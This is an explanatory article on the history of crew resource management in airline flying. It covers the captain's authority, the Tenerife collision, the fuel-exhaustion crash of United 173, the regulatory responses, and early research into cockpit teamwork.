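# Crew resource management: its origins in airline accidents, its record, and its spread to medicine and human-AI teams

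## What is crew resource management, and how was a flight crew organised before it?

Crew resource management (CRM) is the practice of using all available information, equipment and people to run a flight safely and efficiently. The term also covers the training that teaches crews to do this. The usual wording of the definition comes from John Lauber, a psychologist who served on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Robert Helmreich and Clayton Foushee, psychologists who helped found the field, credit it to him in their chapter of the standard textbook *Crew Resource Management* and date it to 1984. Airlines first called the practice "cockpit" resource management, then changed the word to "crew" in the mid-1980s as the training began to include people who work outside the cockpit. *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004),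 guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to US airlines, lists flight attendants, dispatchers, mechanics and air traffic controllers among the people whose knowledge a crew should use.

Crew resource management training covers communication, leadership, decision making, workload management and awareness of the situation. Aviation people call these "non-technical skills" to distinguish them from handling the aircraft. According to *Whither CRM?*, a review of the training by Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), the law now requires it for both pilots and cabin crew. Much of the content is older than the name. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Crew Resource Management*, pilots had long talked about "airmanship", "captaincy" and "crew co-operation", but nobody had defined these terms or taught them formally.

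*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, gives the routine example of a crew taxiing at an airport that neither pilot knows. A wrong turn there can put the aircraft on a runway that someone else is using, so the pilot who is steering calls out each turn and holding point well before reaching it. The other pilot checks the call against the route the controller has cleared and confirms or corrects it, and both watch the turn. A steering pilot who is unsure can ask instead whether the next turn is to the right. The crew uses a chart, a radio clearance and the second pilot's check, so one pilot can catch the other's mistake before the aircraft turns.

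### Three people in the cockpit

A large airliner of the 1970s normally had three people on the flight deck. The captain sat in the left front seat and the first officer, or copilot, in the right, each with a set of flight controls. The flight engineer (called the second officer at some airlines) sat behind them at a side panel of gauges and switches, managing the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and pressurisation systems and monitoring the engines. US airlines had to carry a flight engineer on any aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes) whose type the FAA had certificated before 2 January 1964, a rule that was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). For later types, the FAA set the minimum crew when it approved the design.

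Jets with two pilots and no engineer had flown in the United States since the mid-1960s, beginning with the early DC-9 and the British BAC-111. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives their share by 1980 as about 24 percent of the scheduled airline fleet and 42 percent of passenger departures. President Reagan appointed the task force because the largest US pilots' union objected to the FAA's approval of a new DC-9 model for two pilots. The union and its allies wanted a third crew member to share the workload, look out for other aircraft and help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines, supported by many pilots, replied that automation had taken over much of the engineer's work, and that a third person with little to do would grow bored and distract the other two. The task force unanimously judged the two-person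 crew safe.

Both camps were arguing about redundancy, or how many people a cockpit needs so that one catches what another misses. Clayton Foushee, then at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, raised a different problem in *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet*, his 1984 survey of research on small groups and flight crews. He observed that the extra crew members had too often failed to provide the safety margin designers expected. Sometimes the captain did not heed a warning, and sometimes a crew member had the relevant information but never passed it on.

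The structure of the crew helps to explain both failures. Only the captain could give binding orders. The first officer might fly the aircraft on alternate legs, calling for flaps or a checklist, but only for as long as the captain allowed it. The flight engineer could report a low fuel state or a failing pump and recommend an action. Neither could overrule the captain, and some airlines discouraged them from even trying to correct him. Foushee learned from a colleague that a major airline's 1952 guidelines for pilot proficiency checks stated that the first officer should not correct the captain's errors. This is second-hand evidence of one airline's rule, but it fits Shively and colleagues' description of early airline captains as solo performers in a job that selected for and rewarded independence. As aircraft grew too complex for one pilot, airlines added crew members, who kept concentrating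 on their own tasks.

### The captain's command

The captain's authority rests on law as well as custom. Under the general US rule, the "pilot in command" is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and is the final authority over it (US federal regulations, eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). The rule covers private pilots as well as airline captains. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any operating rule as far as the emergency requires, but may later have to explain the decision to the FAA in writing. AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, compares this power to that of ships' captains in the days of sail. The US wording has changed little since the 1930s, according to the aviation news publisher AIN (2018).

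Airline captains have more authority than this over their crew, but less over the flight. Under the eCFR's *Flight Operations*, the rules for scheduled airlines, a captain in flight has full control and authority "without limitation" over the other crew members and their duties, whether or not the captain holds the certificates for those duties. A captain with no flight engineer's certificate could direct the engineer at the panel. The airline itself, however, has what the regulations call operational control. An aircraft dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility with the captain for planning, delaying and releasing the flight, and nobody on board has a comparable share. The dispatcher also follows the flight's progress and can cancel or re-route it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. AIN treats this as the main difference between an airline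 captain and the master of a ship.

Putting one person in charge has practical benefits. Some emergencies leave only seconds for a decision, and two pilots with equal authority could make opposite inputs or each wait for the other to act. Someone must also divide the work. Usually one pilot flies and the other handles the radio, but when something breaks, the captain may have the first officer do both while the captain runs the checklist and chooses another airport. Shively and colleagues use this as an example of a crew sensibly shifting its workload.

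Some simulator evidence supports this. Foushee and a colleague analysed cockpit conversations on simulated Boeing 747 flights and found that crews who used more commands made fewer flying errors, such as missing speed limits, flying at the wrong altitude and failing to hand over the controls formally. The finding is a correlation, and good crews may simply be clearer about who does what. Foushee also cautioned that a captain who overuses commands may do harm, and noted that the same message can be given as an order, a remark or a question. In the same recordings, crews who more often acknowledged one another's messages made fewer errors overall.

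CRM left the captain with the final say, and the US rules in force in 2026 still give the captain authority "without limitation". It sought to change the information that reaches the captain before a decision. In its guidance, the FAA tells airlines to make clear in their manuals and training that a pilot will suffer no consequences for appropriately questioning another pilot's decision.

### The authority gradient

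Human-factors specialists use the term "authority gradient" for the difference in authority between a leader and the rest of the crew. The gradient is steep when the leader's rank, experience or manner gives them far more authority than the others, and flat when nobody clearly has more than anyone else. Regulations set only part of it. A new copilot flying with a captain who is a senior manager faces a much steeper gradient than an experienced copilot flying with a recently promoted captain, though both captains have the same legal powers.

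Foushee describes a 1979 commuter airline crash in the north-eastern United States that shows how steep the difference in authority between captain and first officer could be. The captain was a gruff vice-president of the company with a history of not acknowledging what others said in the cockpit, and the first officer was a recent hire still on probation. The captain apparently became incapacitated in flight, and the first officer did not take control. In an incident reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential database of incident reports from pilots and controllers, a copilot repeatedly told his captain about a speed restriction from air traffic control. The captain answered that he would do what he wanted. The controller then told the crew that they had almost collided with another aircraft, and when the copilot tried to convey the new clearance, the captain told him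 to look out of the window. Foushee worried that one such captain could teach a copilot to keep quiet with every later captain, including those who would have listened.

A flat gradient causes different problems. Two captains rostered together, or two close friends, may each assume that the other is handling a task, and small disagreements can drag on because nobody settles them. In another report from the same database, an alarm went off and then stopped, so the captain took it for a false warning. After landing, he discovered that the warning had been real and that the flight engineer had pulled the circuit breaker. The engineer had asked whether to silence the alarm, heard no answer, and taken this for consent. Foushee offers the case as an example of imprecise communication, but it is also an example of a decision taking effect without anyone having made it. Foushee also cites the psychologist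 Irving Janis, who argued in his theory of "groupthink" that close-knit groups stop passing on unwelcome information because they agree too readily.

The evidence that a steep gradient is dangerous is stronger than the evidence against a flat one. It includes fatal accidents and repeated complaints from junior pilots, whereas Foushee's survey supports the danger of a flat gradient with theory and a few incidents. This difference may reflect how airlines ran their cockpits at the time, when crews with too little hierarchy would have been rare. Early CRM therefore aimed to soften the gradient, as Pollitt and colleagues put it, and its designers had no reason to eliminate it.

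### Pilot flying and pilot monitoring

Besides their ranks, the two pilots have separate roles on each flight. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks that path against the plan, watches the instruments, normally works the radio, and speaks up when something deviates. The pilots commonly swap roles from one flight to the next, but the captain stays in command.

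The monitoring pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying". The FAA replaced the term in its 2004 guidance to stress the monitor's importance, especially during approach and landing, when crews most often fly a sound aircraft into the ground. US airline regulations now also require a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring tasks in the airline's manual.

When the first officer flies, the captain monitors and can correct an error with a word or take the controls. When the captain flies, the first officer monitors and has to contradict a superior to correct an error. Simulator trials that Harper, Kidera and Cullen ran at a major airline and published in 1971 showed how dangerous this can be. Captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a set point on the final approach, in poor weather and visibility. Foushee reports that in roughly a quarter of the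 flights, the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take over.

### What an accident investigation can establish

Most of the public evidence about crews comes from accident reports. An NTSB investigation ends with a statement of probable cause, which is the Board's best judgement of why the accident happened. The report usually lists contributing factors as well, and often includes recommendations to the FAA, airlines or manufacturers, who can decline to follow them. The statement of probable cause does not settle legal liability, and US law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

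Air Florida Flight 90, which struck a bridge and fell into the Potomac River in Washington in January 1982, illustrates the three parts. The Board attributed the accident to the crew's failure to use engine anti-ice, their decision to take off with snow or ice on the wings, and the captain's failure to abandon the take-off when the copilot pointed out odd engine readings. The contributing factors it named included the long wait in falling snow after de-icing and the crew's limited experience of winter operations in jets. In a passage Foushee quotes, it also recommended that pilot training cover "command decision, resource management, role performance, and assertiveness". The Board had evidence that the copilot repeatedly and subtly hinted that something was wrong. The idea that he lacked assertiveness, and that the structure of the cockpit was the reason, was an interpretation, which Foushee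 himself introduces with "possibly".

The words came from the cockpit voice recorder, which picks up the pilots' microphones and the general sound of the cockpit. In the 1970s it used a loop of tape that held the last thirty minutes. The flight data recorder logs values such as speed, altitude and heading, so investigators could compare what a crew said with what the aircraft was doing. *Crew Resource Management (CRM)*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, traces CRM to these recordings, which suggested that many accidents came from neither a technical fault nor poor flying skill.

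A cockpit recording can show whether a first officer spoke, in what tone, how many seconds before impact, and whether anyone answered. It doesn't capture glances or gestures, and anything said more than half an hour before the recording ended was lost. Silence is the hardest thing to interpret because it sounds the same whether the first officer hadn't noticed the problem, thought the captain had already seen it, doubted his own reading of the instruments, or was afraid.

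Testimony from survivors can separate these possibilities, and it sometimes contradicts the obvious guess. One copilot reported that his captain had climbed through an assigned altitude of 21,000 feet. The copilot first mentioned it too quietly for the captain to hear. When he mentioned it again and pointed at the altimeter, the captain descended. A listener with only the recording, as after a fatal collision, might have suspected that the captain was intimidating. But the copilot wrote that the captain was very approachable and that he had no real reason to hold back. He blamed a bad habit, which he thought was common among copilots, of double-checking everything before saying anything to the captain.

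The same caution applies to the accident statistics. By the late 1960s and the 1970s, jet engines, better instruments and more automation had sharply reduced accidents from mechanical failure, and Shively and colleagues write that most new accidents were related to the crew. Foushee put the share due to human error at about 65 percent in 1984, and the FAA's 2004 guidance gives human error as a contributing factor in 60 to 80 percent of accidents and incidents. Such a share can rise while crews perform as before. If an airline system has ten accidents a year, five mechanical and five from crew error, and better engines prevent four of the mechanical ones, the crew's share rises from half to five in six. "Human error" also includes one person's slips, so it doesn't necessarily mean poor teamwork. But engineers had removed much of the mechanical risk they could, and the accidents that remained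 included a collision between two airworthy jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife in 1977 and the 1978 crash of United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel while its crew worked on a landing-gear problem.

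## What happened at Tenerife and on United 173?

### Two jumbo jets on one runway

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided at Los Rodeos airport on the Spanish island of Tenerife. KLM Flight 4805, a charter from Amsterdam, and Pan American Flight 1736, which had come from Los Angeles through New York, were both bound for Las Palmas on the neighbouring island of Gran Canaria. While they were in the air, a bomb exploded in the terminal at Las Palmas, and the threat of a second bomb closed the airport. Much of its traffic, including both 747s, diverted to Los Rodeos. The collision killed 583 people, including all 248 aboard the KLM aircraft and 335 of the 396 aboard the Pan Am one, and is still the deadliest accident in aviation history.

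The apron at Los Rodeos soon filled, and parked aircraft blocked the taxiway beside the runway, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study that draws on the Spanish accident report. When Las Palmas reopened, the Pan Am crew still had their passengers on board and were ready to leave, but the KLM aircraft was in their way. The KLM captain had let his passengers off and then loaded 55,500 litres of fuel, which he expected to take about half an hour. The flight to Las Palmas takes only about 25 minutes, so investigators believed he refuelled to avoid a long wait for fuel there before returning to Amsterdam.

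The KLM captain also faced a legal limit on his crew's working day. Until the end of 1976, Dutch captains had wide discretion to extend the day to finish a flight. New rules then set an absolute limit and exposed captains who broke it to prosecution. The limit was too complicated for crews to calculate in the cockpit, so KLM advised them to ask the company. The captain called Amsterdam from Tenerife by long-range radio. The operations office told him that there seemed to be no problem if he took off before a certain time, and that it would send a message to Las Palmas if he risked exceeding the limit.

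The weather was also getting worse. The poor visibility at Los Rodeos came mostly from low cloud blowing across the runway, which could cut visibility from a kilometre to almost nothing and then lift again. Seventeen minutes before the accident, observers reported that a pilot could see two to three kilometres along the runway. Five minutes before it, the figure was 300 metres. The tower could not see either aircraft, and the airport had no ground radar, according to an interview in Smithsonian Magazine.

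Because the taxiway was blocked, the controllers sent both aircraft down the runway. The KLM crew were to taxi to the far end, turn around and wait. The Pan Am crew were to follow them and leave the runway by the third exit on the left. One of the Pan Am pilots thought he had heard "first", so the crew asked again, and the controller counted out "one, two, three". The instruction still puzzled them because, according to *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated transcript by the US television science series NOVA, the third exit required a turn of roughly 135 degrees, almost doubling back, while the fourth led off at an easy angle. The copilot wondered aloud whether the controller was counting differently. They passed the third exit in the cloud and were still on the runway, heading for the fourth, when the KLM aircraft began its take-off.

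### The last minute before the collision

An airliner needs two clearances before it takes off. The route clearance specifies where the crew will fly once airborne, and the take-off clearance permits them to start down the runway. At Tenerife the KLM crew received only the route clearance.

As the KLM aircraft was lined up at the end of the runway, the first officer told his captain to wait because they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain said that he knew, and told him to ask for it. The first officer radioed that they were ready for take-off and waiting for their clearance. The controller gave them a route, with the beacon to fly to, the height to climb to and the direction to turn "after takeoff". At 17:06:09 the first officer began to read this back. The captain released the brakes during the readback, which the first officer ended with the words "we're now at takeoff".

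The controller had not cleared anyone to take off, and he apparently understood the phrase to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. He said "Okay", paused for about two seconds, and added, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." At the same moment, the Pan Am crew, uneasy about what they had heard, radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and for three or four seconds the KLM cockpit heard a shrill whistle over both. The investigators judged that the controller's instruction was less clear than it should have been but still intelligible.

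The next exchange came through without interference. The controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when they had left the runway, and they agreed. By then the KLM aircraft had been rolling for about 20 seconds. The KLM flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain did not catch the question, so the engineer repeated it and named the Pan American. The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes", and nobody raised the matter again. The collision came at 17:06:47, about 13 seconds later by the investigators' account and just under 12 by the times in the transcript. The Pan Am crew saw the KLM aircraft come out of the cloud about nine seconds before it hit them, and their captain opened the throttles but could not get off the runway in time.

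### The Spanish and Dutch findings

Spain ran the investigation because the accident happened on its territory. In the *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, investigators gave the fundamental cause as four failures by the KLM captain:

1. He took off without clearance.
2. He did not obey the tower's instruction to stand by.
3. He did not abandon the take-off when the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway.
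4. He assured his flight engineer, emphatically, that the Pan Am aircraft had left it.

The investigators then asked how so experienced a pilot could make such a basic error after repeated warnings. They pointed first to the tension caused by the duty limit and the worsening weather, since the captain might have to cancel the flight if he waited, and then to the drifting cloud and the overlapping radio calls. They also listed as contributing factors the unusual traffic, the Pan Am crew's missed exit, and the poor wording of the first officer's "at takeoff" and the controller's "Okay". But they thought the "Okay" made no difference because the captain's aircraft had already been moving for more than six seconds. They called the missed exit "not very relevant" because the Pan Am crew never reported the runway clear and twice said that they were on it.

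The Netherlands Aviation Safety Board (1979) published its own comments, which gave the missed exit much more prominence. In its statement of cause, reproduced by the online accident database Aviation Safety Network, the board accepted that the KLM take-off was "premature", but named this "in combination with a number of other coinciding circumstances". It held that a collision resulted because the Pan Am aircraft had missed the correct intersection and was still on the runway.

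If the Pan Am crew had taken the third exit, the KLM captain's illegal take-off might have hurt nobody. But their error does not explain why he started to roll without permission, or why he carried on after hearing a question about the other aircraft. Spain, the Netherlands and the United States each had an interest in who was blamed, since the controllers were Spanish, KLM was Dutch and Pan Am was American. According to the Smithsonian interview, each country tended to shift the blame elsewhere in the months before the official report.

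### United 173 and an hour of fuel

The second accident developed over about an hour, and the crew had good visibility throughout. United Airlines Flight 173, a four-engined DC-8 with 189 people on board, was approaching Portland, Oregon, from Denver on the evening of 28 December 1978. The first officer was flying. When the captain lowered the landing gear, the crew felt a heavy thump and the aircraft yawed to the right. The green light for the nose wheel came on, but the lights for the main wheels did not.

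Investigators later found that corrosion had weakened a joint in the mechanism that raises and lowers the right main gear. The joint pulled apart, the wheels dropped freely, and the impact damaged the switch that should have lit the cockpit light. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), the gear was fully down. The flight engineer checked mechanical indicators on top of the wings, which showed both main wheels locked, and the airline's manual allowed the captain to land on that evidence. The captain chose to circle at 5,000 feet while the crew ran further checks, called the company's maintenance staff and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing.

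The aircraft began circling at about 17:12 with 13,334 pounds of fuel, or about six tonnes. With the gear down and the flaps partly out, it burned about 13,209 pounds an hour, or 220 pounds a minute. At that rate, the tanks would be empty in just under 61 minutes, at about 18:13. United's planning figures allowed 7,800 pounds for 45 minutes of circling at that height with the gear and flaps retracted, or about 173 pounds a minute. The same fuel would then have lasted roughly 77 minutes.

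The table sets the steady burn against what the captain reported and planned.

| Time | Fuel left at 220 lb a minute | What the captain reported or planned |
|---|---|---|
| 17:12 | 13,334 lb | Starts to circle |
| about 17:40 | about 7,200 lb | Tells the company he has about 7,000 lb |
| 17:49 | about 5,200 lb | Reads 5,000 lb from the gauge |
| 18:05 | about 1,700 lb | Plans to land by now, with 4,000 lb left |
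| about 18:13 | none | Crash follows at about 18:15 |

The gauge readings agree with the calculation, so the crew had accurate figures. At 17:49 the captain had 5,000 pounds and planned to land 16 minutes later with 4,000, although 16 minutes of circling would use about 3,500. A pilot who flew Boeing 747s for the US Air Force and writes as Eddie on the site Code 7700 describes a quick way to see this. On a four-engined aircraft, the hourly fuel flow shown for one engine equals what all four burn in 15 minutes. Eddie guesses that each gauge showed around 7,000 pounds an hour, but the NTSB's numbers imply about 3,300. Even at the lower rate, another 15 minutes would have left the crew with about 1,700 pounds.

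### What the crew said about the fuel

Shortly before 17:48, the first officer asked the flight engineer how much fuel they had, and the engineer told him five thousand pounds. About a minute later, the first officer asked the captain the same question. The captain read out "Five" and remarked that the fuel pump lights were starting to blink. Those lights come on at about 5,000 pounds, so the captain had two indications that about that much fuel remained.

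The captain then asked the engineer to work out the landing weight for "another fifteen minutes", assuming three or four thousand pounds of fuel would still be on board. "Fifteen minutes?" asked the first officer. The engineer said this was not enough and would "really run us low on fuel here". This was the clearest warning anyone gave while there was still time to land. The captain kept to his plan and had the engineer tell the company's Portland office that they would land with about 4,000 pounds. When the office asked whether that meant about five past six, the captain confirmed it.

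A few minutes later, the first officer asked about the fuel for a third time, and the engineer reported 4,000 pounds, 1,000 in each main tank. The captain then sent the engineer to check on the cabin preparations. He said he did not want to hurry the flight attendants but would like to land in another ten minutes or so. The engineer, whose panel held the fuel gauges, was out of the cockpit for about four minutes while the two pilots discussed brakes and evacuation.

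The engineer came back, described the passengers' mood and said that the cabin needed two or three more minutes. He added that they had "about three on the fuel and that's it". The airport was then about five nautical miles (9 km) away. The captain said "Okay" and began discussing which pumps to switch off if the wheels collapsed on landing. The first officer told the controller that they would land in about five minutes, and the captain later said three, four or five. When the controller asked how much fuel they had, the captain began to say four thousand and corrected it to three. As the aircraft flew away from the airport, the crew tested a warning horn and discussed whether the brakes' anti-skid system would work, and nobody suggested turning back towards the runway.

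United 173 was about 17 nautical miles from the airport when the senior flight attendant reported that the cabin was ready. The captain said they would go in and land in about five minutes. At almost the same moment, the first officer told him that they had lost an engine. "Why?" asked the captain. "Fuel," said the first officer. The captain insisted that there must still be a thousand pounds in the tank. The engineer opened valves to feed the engines from whichever tanks still held fuel, and the first officer urged the captain to get the aircraft on the ground. On the way in, the captain had the engineer reset a circuit breaker to see whether the gear lights would come on. The remaining engines failed, and the aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb about six nautical miles short of the airport. Eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer died.

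The NTSB gave the probable cause of the United 173 crash as the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond to his crew's remarks about it, because he was preoccupied with the landing gear and the emergency preparations. As a contributing factor, it found that the first officer and flight engineer had either not fully grasped how serious the fuel shortage was or not managed to get their worry across to him.

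The Board's "either ... or" matters because the two possibilities call for different remedies. A first officer who knows that the aircraft has twelve minutes of fuel but only hints at it needs to learn to speak plainly, while one who has never converted pounds of fuel into minutes needs to do that calculation. The recording has some evidence for each. The engineer's "not enough" and the first officer's repeated questions suggest that both were worried. But after the first engine failed, the engineer remarked that the fuel "sure went to hell all of a sudden" and that he had told them they had four thousand, which suggests that the burn rate had surprised him. None of the crew said on the tape how many minutes of fuel were left.

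### How much does hierarchy explain?

Almost all the evidence for the usual account of Tenerife, in which nobody dared to contradict the captain, comes from the last fifteen seconds, when the engineer asked the right question twice and gave up after one confident answer. The Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's "great prestige" may have kept the other two from objecting further. They attributed this more to trust than to fear, because they thought it was hard for the crew to imagine such an expert pilot making such an error. All three men died, and we can't tell from the recording whether the engineer was still worried or the captain had reassured him.

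Less than a minute earlier, the first officer had told the captain plainly that they had no clearance, and the captain had given way. The first officer's behaviour when the captain moved off the second time is harder to interpret. He was in the middle of a long radio message, and he added that they were "at takeoff" without telling the captain that they did not yet have permission. He may have been unwilling to correct the captain twice in half a minute. He may also have mistaken the route clearance for a take-off clearance, as NOVA's annotators think the captain did. The controller's message contained both "cleared" and "takeoff", so a crew in a hurry could easily have made that mistake.

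When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood from the first officer's phrase that the KLM crew were taking off. The controller, who could not see the runway, had little chance of doing better. Radio communication then failed at a critical moment, because pilots and controllers shared one frequency on which two people speaking at once could drown each other out. According to NOVA, officials standardised aviation phrases worldwide after the accident.

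The duty limit is the least certain of these explanations. The captain's call to Amsterdam shows that he had it in mind, and the investigators heard some anxiety in the cockpit conversation. They also inferred, partly because someone had just switched off the windscreen wipers, that the crew felt sudden relief after the difficult turn at the end of the runway. Both the anxiety and the relief are informed guesses about the crew's state of mind. The limit may explain the captain's haste, but it applied to every Dutch crew that spring.

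Hierarchy probably explains why the engineer's question went no further, and perhaps why the first officer did not stop the captain a second time. It does much less to explain why the captain thought he could go, and it does not explain why the tower did not notice or why another aircraft was in the way. Better radio procedure or ground radar might have prevented the collision without any change in how the KLM crew treated their captain.

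United 173 fits the usual account less well. The captain asked for fuel figures and accepted the ones he was given. There is no rebuke on the tape, and the first officer called the others "buddy". An off-duty captain was also in the cockpit for part of the delay, and the NTSB's account attributes no warning about fuel to him either. United's operations manual already told crew members to advise the captain immediately of any unsafe departure from procedure. The NTSB said that a captain's stature and style "may exert subtle pressure" on a crew to go along with him, but this was a general remark, and it cited no instance from the flight.

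The Board had much firmer evidence about how the crew divided the work. Nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel. The captain did not tell the flight attendants how long they had to prepare, although the manual required it, and nobody set a time to begin the approach whether or not the cabin was ready. The Board thought the aircraft could have landed 30 to 40 minutes after the fault appeared. At the steady burn rate, it would then have had about 4,500 to 6,700 pounds of fuel left.

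The fuel gauges played a smaller part. United had fitted new ones in 1978, with three digits that the crew had to multiply by 100 for each tank but by 1,000 for the total. Near the end, the captain described one tank as falling from a thousand pounds to zero, when it had probably fallen from a hundred. By then the accident was inevitable, and the Board found no sign of this mistake in the earlier remarks. The Board also found that, even in working order, the gauge for the total could probably read up to 1,239 pounds too high, which had more bearing on the crew's fuel margin. A reading of 3,000 pounds might have meant fewer than 1,800.

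Airlines could also have tackled the problem without changing the way crews talk. In 1981 the NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines print in their manuals the amount of fuel below which a crew should not delay landing. The Board had found a captain who did not know how much fuel an approach required, and other crews on the same type of aircraft gave widely different estimates. The FAA replied that existing fuel-planning rules were sufficient and refused twice. In April 1982 the Board closed the matter as "unacceptable action".

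An earlier accident shows that a crew can lose track of the flight without a domineering captain. On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed TriStar approaching Miami, saw no green light for the nose wheel. They levelled off at 2,000 feet on the autopilot and tried to work out whether the bulb had failed. The captain and first officer struggled with the light fitting while the flight engineer climbed into a bay below the cockpit to look at the wheel. Somebody apparently nudged the controls and released the autopilot's hold on the altitude. The aircraft sank slowly into the Everglades, killing about 100 people. Investigators attributed the crash to the crew's failure to watch their instruments during the last four minutes. The first officer spoke up as soon as he noticed that something had happened to the altitude, a few seconds before impact. A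 more assertive copilot could not have helped earlier, because nobody had noticed the descent.

### The recommendation and the FAA's reply

The NTSB adopted its United 173 report on 7 June 1979. The Board called the accident an example of a recurring problem, "a breakdown in cockpit management and teamwork" while a crew dealt with a malfunction. It wrote in its analysis that assertiveness training should be part of the standard curriculum for all airline cockpit and cabin crew. NASA held an industry workshop on the same problem that year.

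The formal recommendation, A-79-47, was more cautious. The Board asked the FAA to issue a bulletin directing its inspectors to "urge" airlines to teach crews the principles of "flight deck resource management". The training was to emphasise "the merits of participative management" for captains and assertiveness for everyone else in the cockpit. This matched the Board's finding on United 173 that the captain did not act on what he heard and the others did not make him. The recommendation did not directly address a crew in which nobody has calculated how long the fuel will last.

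According to the FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*, the FAA replied on 22 August 1979 that it was preparing a bulletin telling inspectors to urge their airlines to include resource management in crew training. The bulletin, issued that November, did not require airlines to provide the training, but the Board had asked only that the FAA urge them to. In March 1980 the Board wrote that the bulletin fulfilled the intent of A-79-47 and closed the recommendation as "acceptable action". The Board made much the same request after the Air Florida crash of 1982.

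## What convinced the industry that teamwork was the problem?

When the NTSB asked for training in flight deck management in June 1979, researchers had been studying the problem for years. Much of their evidence came from accidents before Tenerife and United 173, so the case for training didn't depend on how people interpreted the cockpit recordings from those two crashes.

### The European forerunners

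David Beaty, a British novelist and former airline pilot, published *The Human Factor in Aircraft Accidents* in 1969. Investigators at the time often stopped at a verdict of "pilot error", and Beaty objected that this said who had made the mistake but not why. He turned to psychology to explain why trained, healthy pilots misread instruments or continued approaches that were going wrong. He argued from accident cases, which can illustrate a weakness but can't show how common it is.

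Elwyn Edwards, a British human-factors specialist, offered a way to classify such mistakes. His 1972 SHEL model divides a flying operation into software (rules, manuals and checklists), hardware, environment and "liveware" (people). Problems tend to arise where two parts fit together badly. United 173's confusing new fuel gauges would count as a poor fit between hardware and liveware. In 1975 Edwards turned to the fit between crew members and described the "trans-cockpit authority gradient", from which the shorter term comes. Helmreich and Foushee credit him with both ideas in their textbook chapter.

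KLM turned Edwards's work into human factors training in the late 1970s, according to *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm). That could be before or after March 1977, when a KLM captain took off without clearance at Tenerife and his aircraft was lost in a collision. If the course was already running, it had failed to prevent the kind of accident it was meant for. *Red Alert*, Helmreich's 2006 magazine history of the training, says the loss at Tenerife prompted KLM to act, which puts the course after the accident. But it was written nearly thirty years later and gives no date for the first class. The safest reading is that Edwards's ideas were in print before the accident and KLM built its course afterwards, though some of the preparation may have started earlier.

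The KLM course covered more than teamwork. The Australian airline Ansett chose KLM's materials in 1982, after looking at what was available. It received a set of slides with recorded commentary on all aspects of flight crew behaviour, including weaknesses in human performance and illusions, which can mislead a pilot flying alone. Captain Frank Hawkins and Edwards, who created the programme, went to Australia in 1985 to teach a two-week course to Ansett's senior managers. American researchers concentrated more on how crew members interacted.

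### Interviews and old accidents

NASA began a research programme on human factors in aviation safety in 1973. At its Ames Research Center, Charles Billings, the test pilot George Cooper and John Lauber, the psychologist whose definition of CRM became standard, interviewed airline pilots about their experience. The pilots' main complaint about their training was that it had left them unprepared to make decisions, lead a crew and communicate with one another, not that it taught flying poorly. These were opinions, but they came from the pilots the airlines would later have to persuade.

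Cooper, Lauber and Maurice White also reviewed jet transport accidents from 1968 to 1976 and found more than 60 that involved failures of decision making, leadership, judgement, communication or crew coordination. Helmreich describes these as American accidents, although the review was worldwide. Foushee's 1984 survey lists the recurring faults. Crews became preoccupied with minor mechanical problems, captains did not delegate tasks or set priorities, and crew members did not monitor the flight, use the information they had or tell one another what they intended to do.

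One of the accidents that researchers singled out was the Everglades crash of 1972, in which three men worked on a landing-gear light while their aircraft descended. Helmreich pairs it with the crash of a Boeing 737 at Chicago's Midway Airport the same year, in which a minor fault also took up the whole crew's attention. The crew had been attending to a light indicating that the flight data recorder was not working. They began the final approach too high and too fast, with the aircraft not yet set up for landing, and raised the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag and reduce lift. When they saw they could not land, they tried to climb away with the speed brakes still up, and 43 of the 61 people on board died.

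The review ended with 1976, so neither Tenerife nor United 173 could have influenced the count. Its weakness is that it included only accidents, and in the 1970s nobody had a comparable record of how crews behaved on ordinary flights. If poor communication appeared in 60 of 100 crashes but also in 60 of 100 flights that landed safely, it would not help explain why aircraft crash. A reviewer who already knows that a flight ended badly is also more likely to see an imprecise remark as a breakdown in communication.

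### Ruffell Smith's simulator flights

A simulator removes part of this difficulty, because every crew can face the same problems and the researcher sees the good performances as well as the bad. H. P. Ruffell Smith, a British specialist in aviation medicine, used one for *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*, which NASA published in January 1979. His original subject was workload rather than teamwork. He wanted to know how workload affected errors, alertness and decisions, and he recorded the pilots' heart rates as well as what they and the aircraft did.

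About twenty experienced three-person crews each flew a complete trip in a Boeing 747 simulator. The first leg, from Washington to New York, was fairly easy. On the second, bound for London, an oil-pressure problem forced the crew to shut down an engine and decide where to land. A hydraulic failure followed. The weather was poor, air traffic control was not much help, and a cabin crew member kept asking the flight engineer for assistance at the worst moments.

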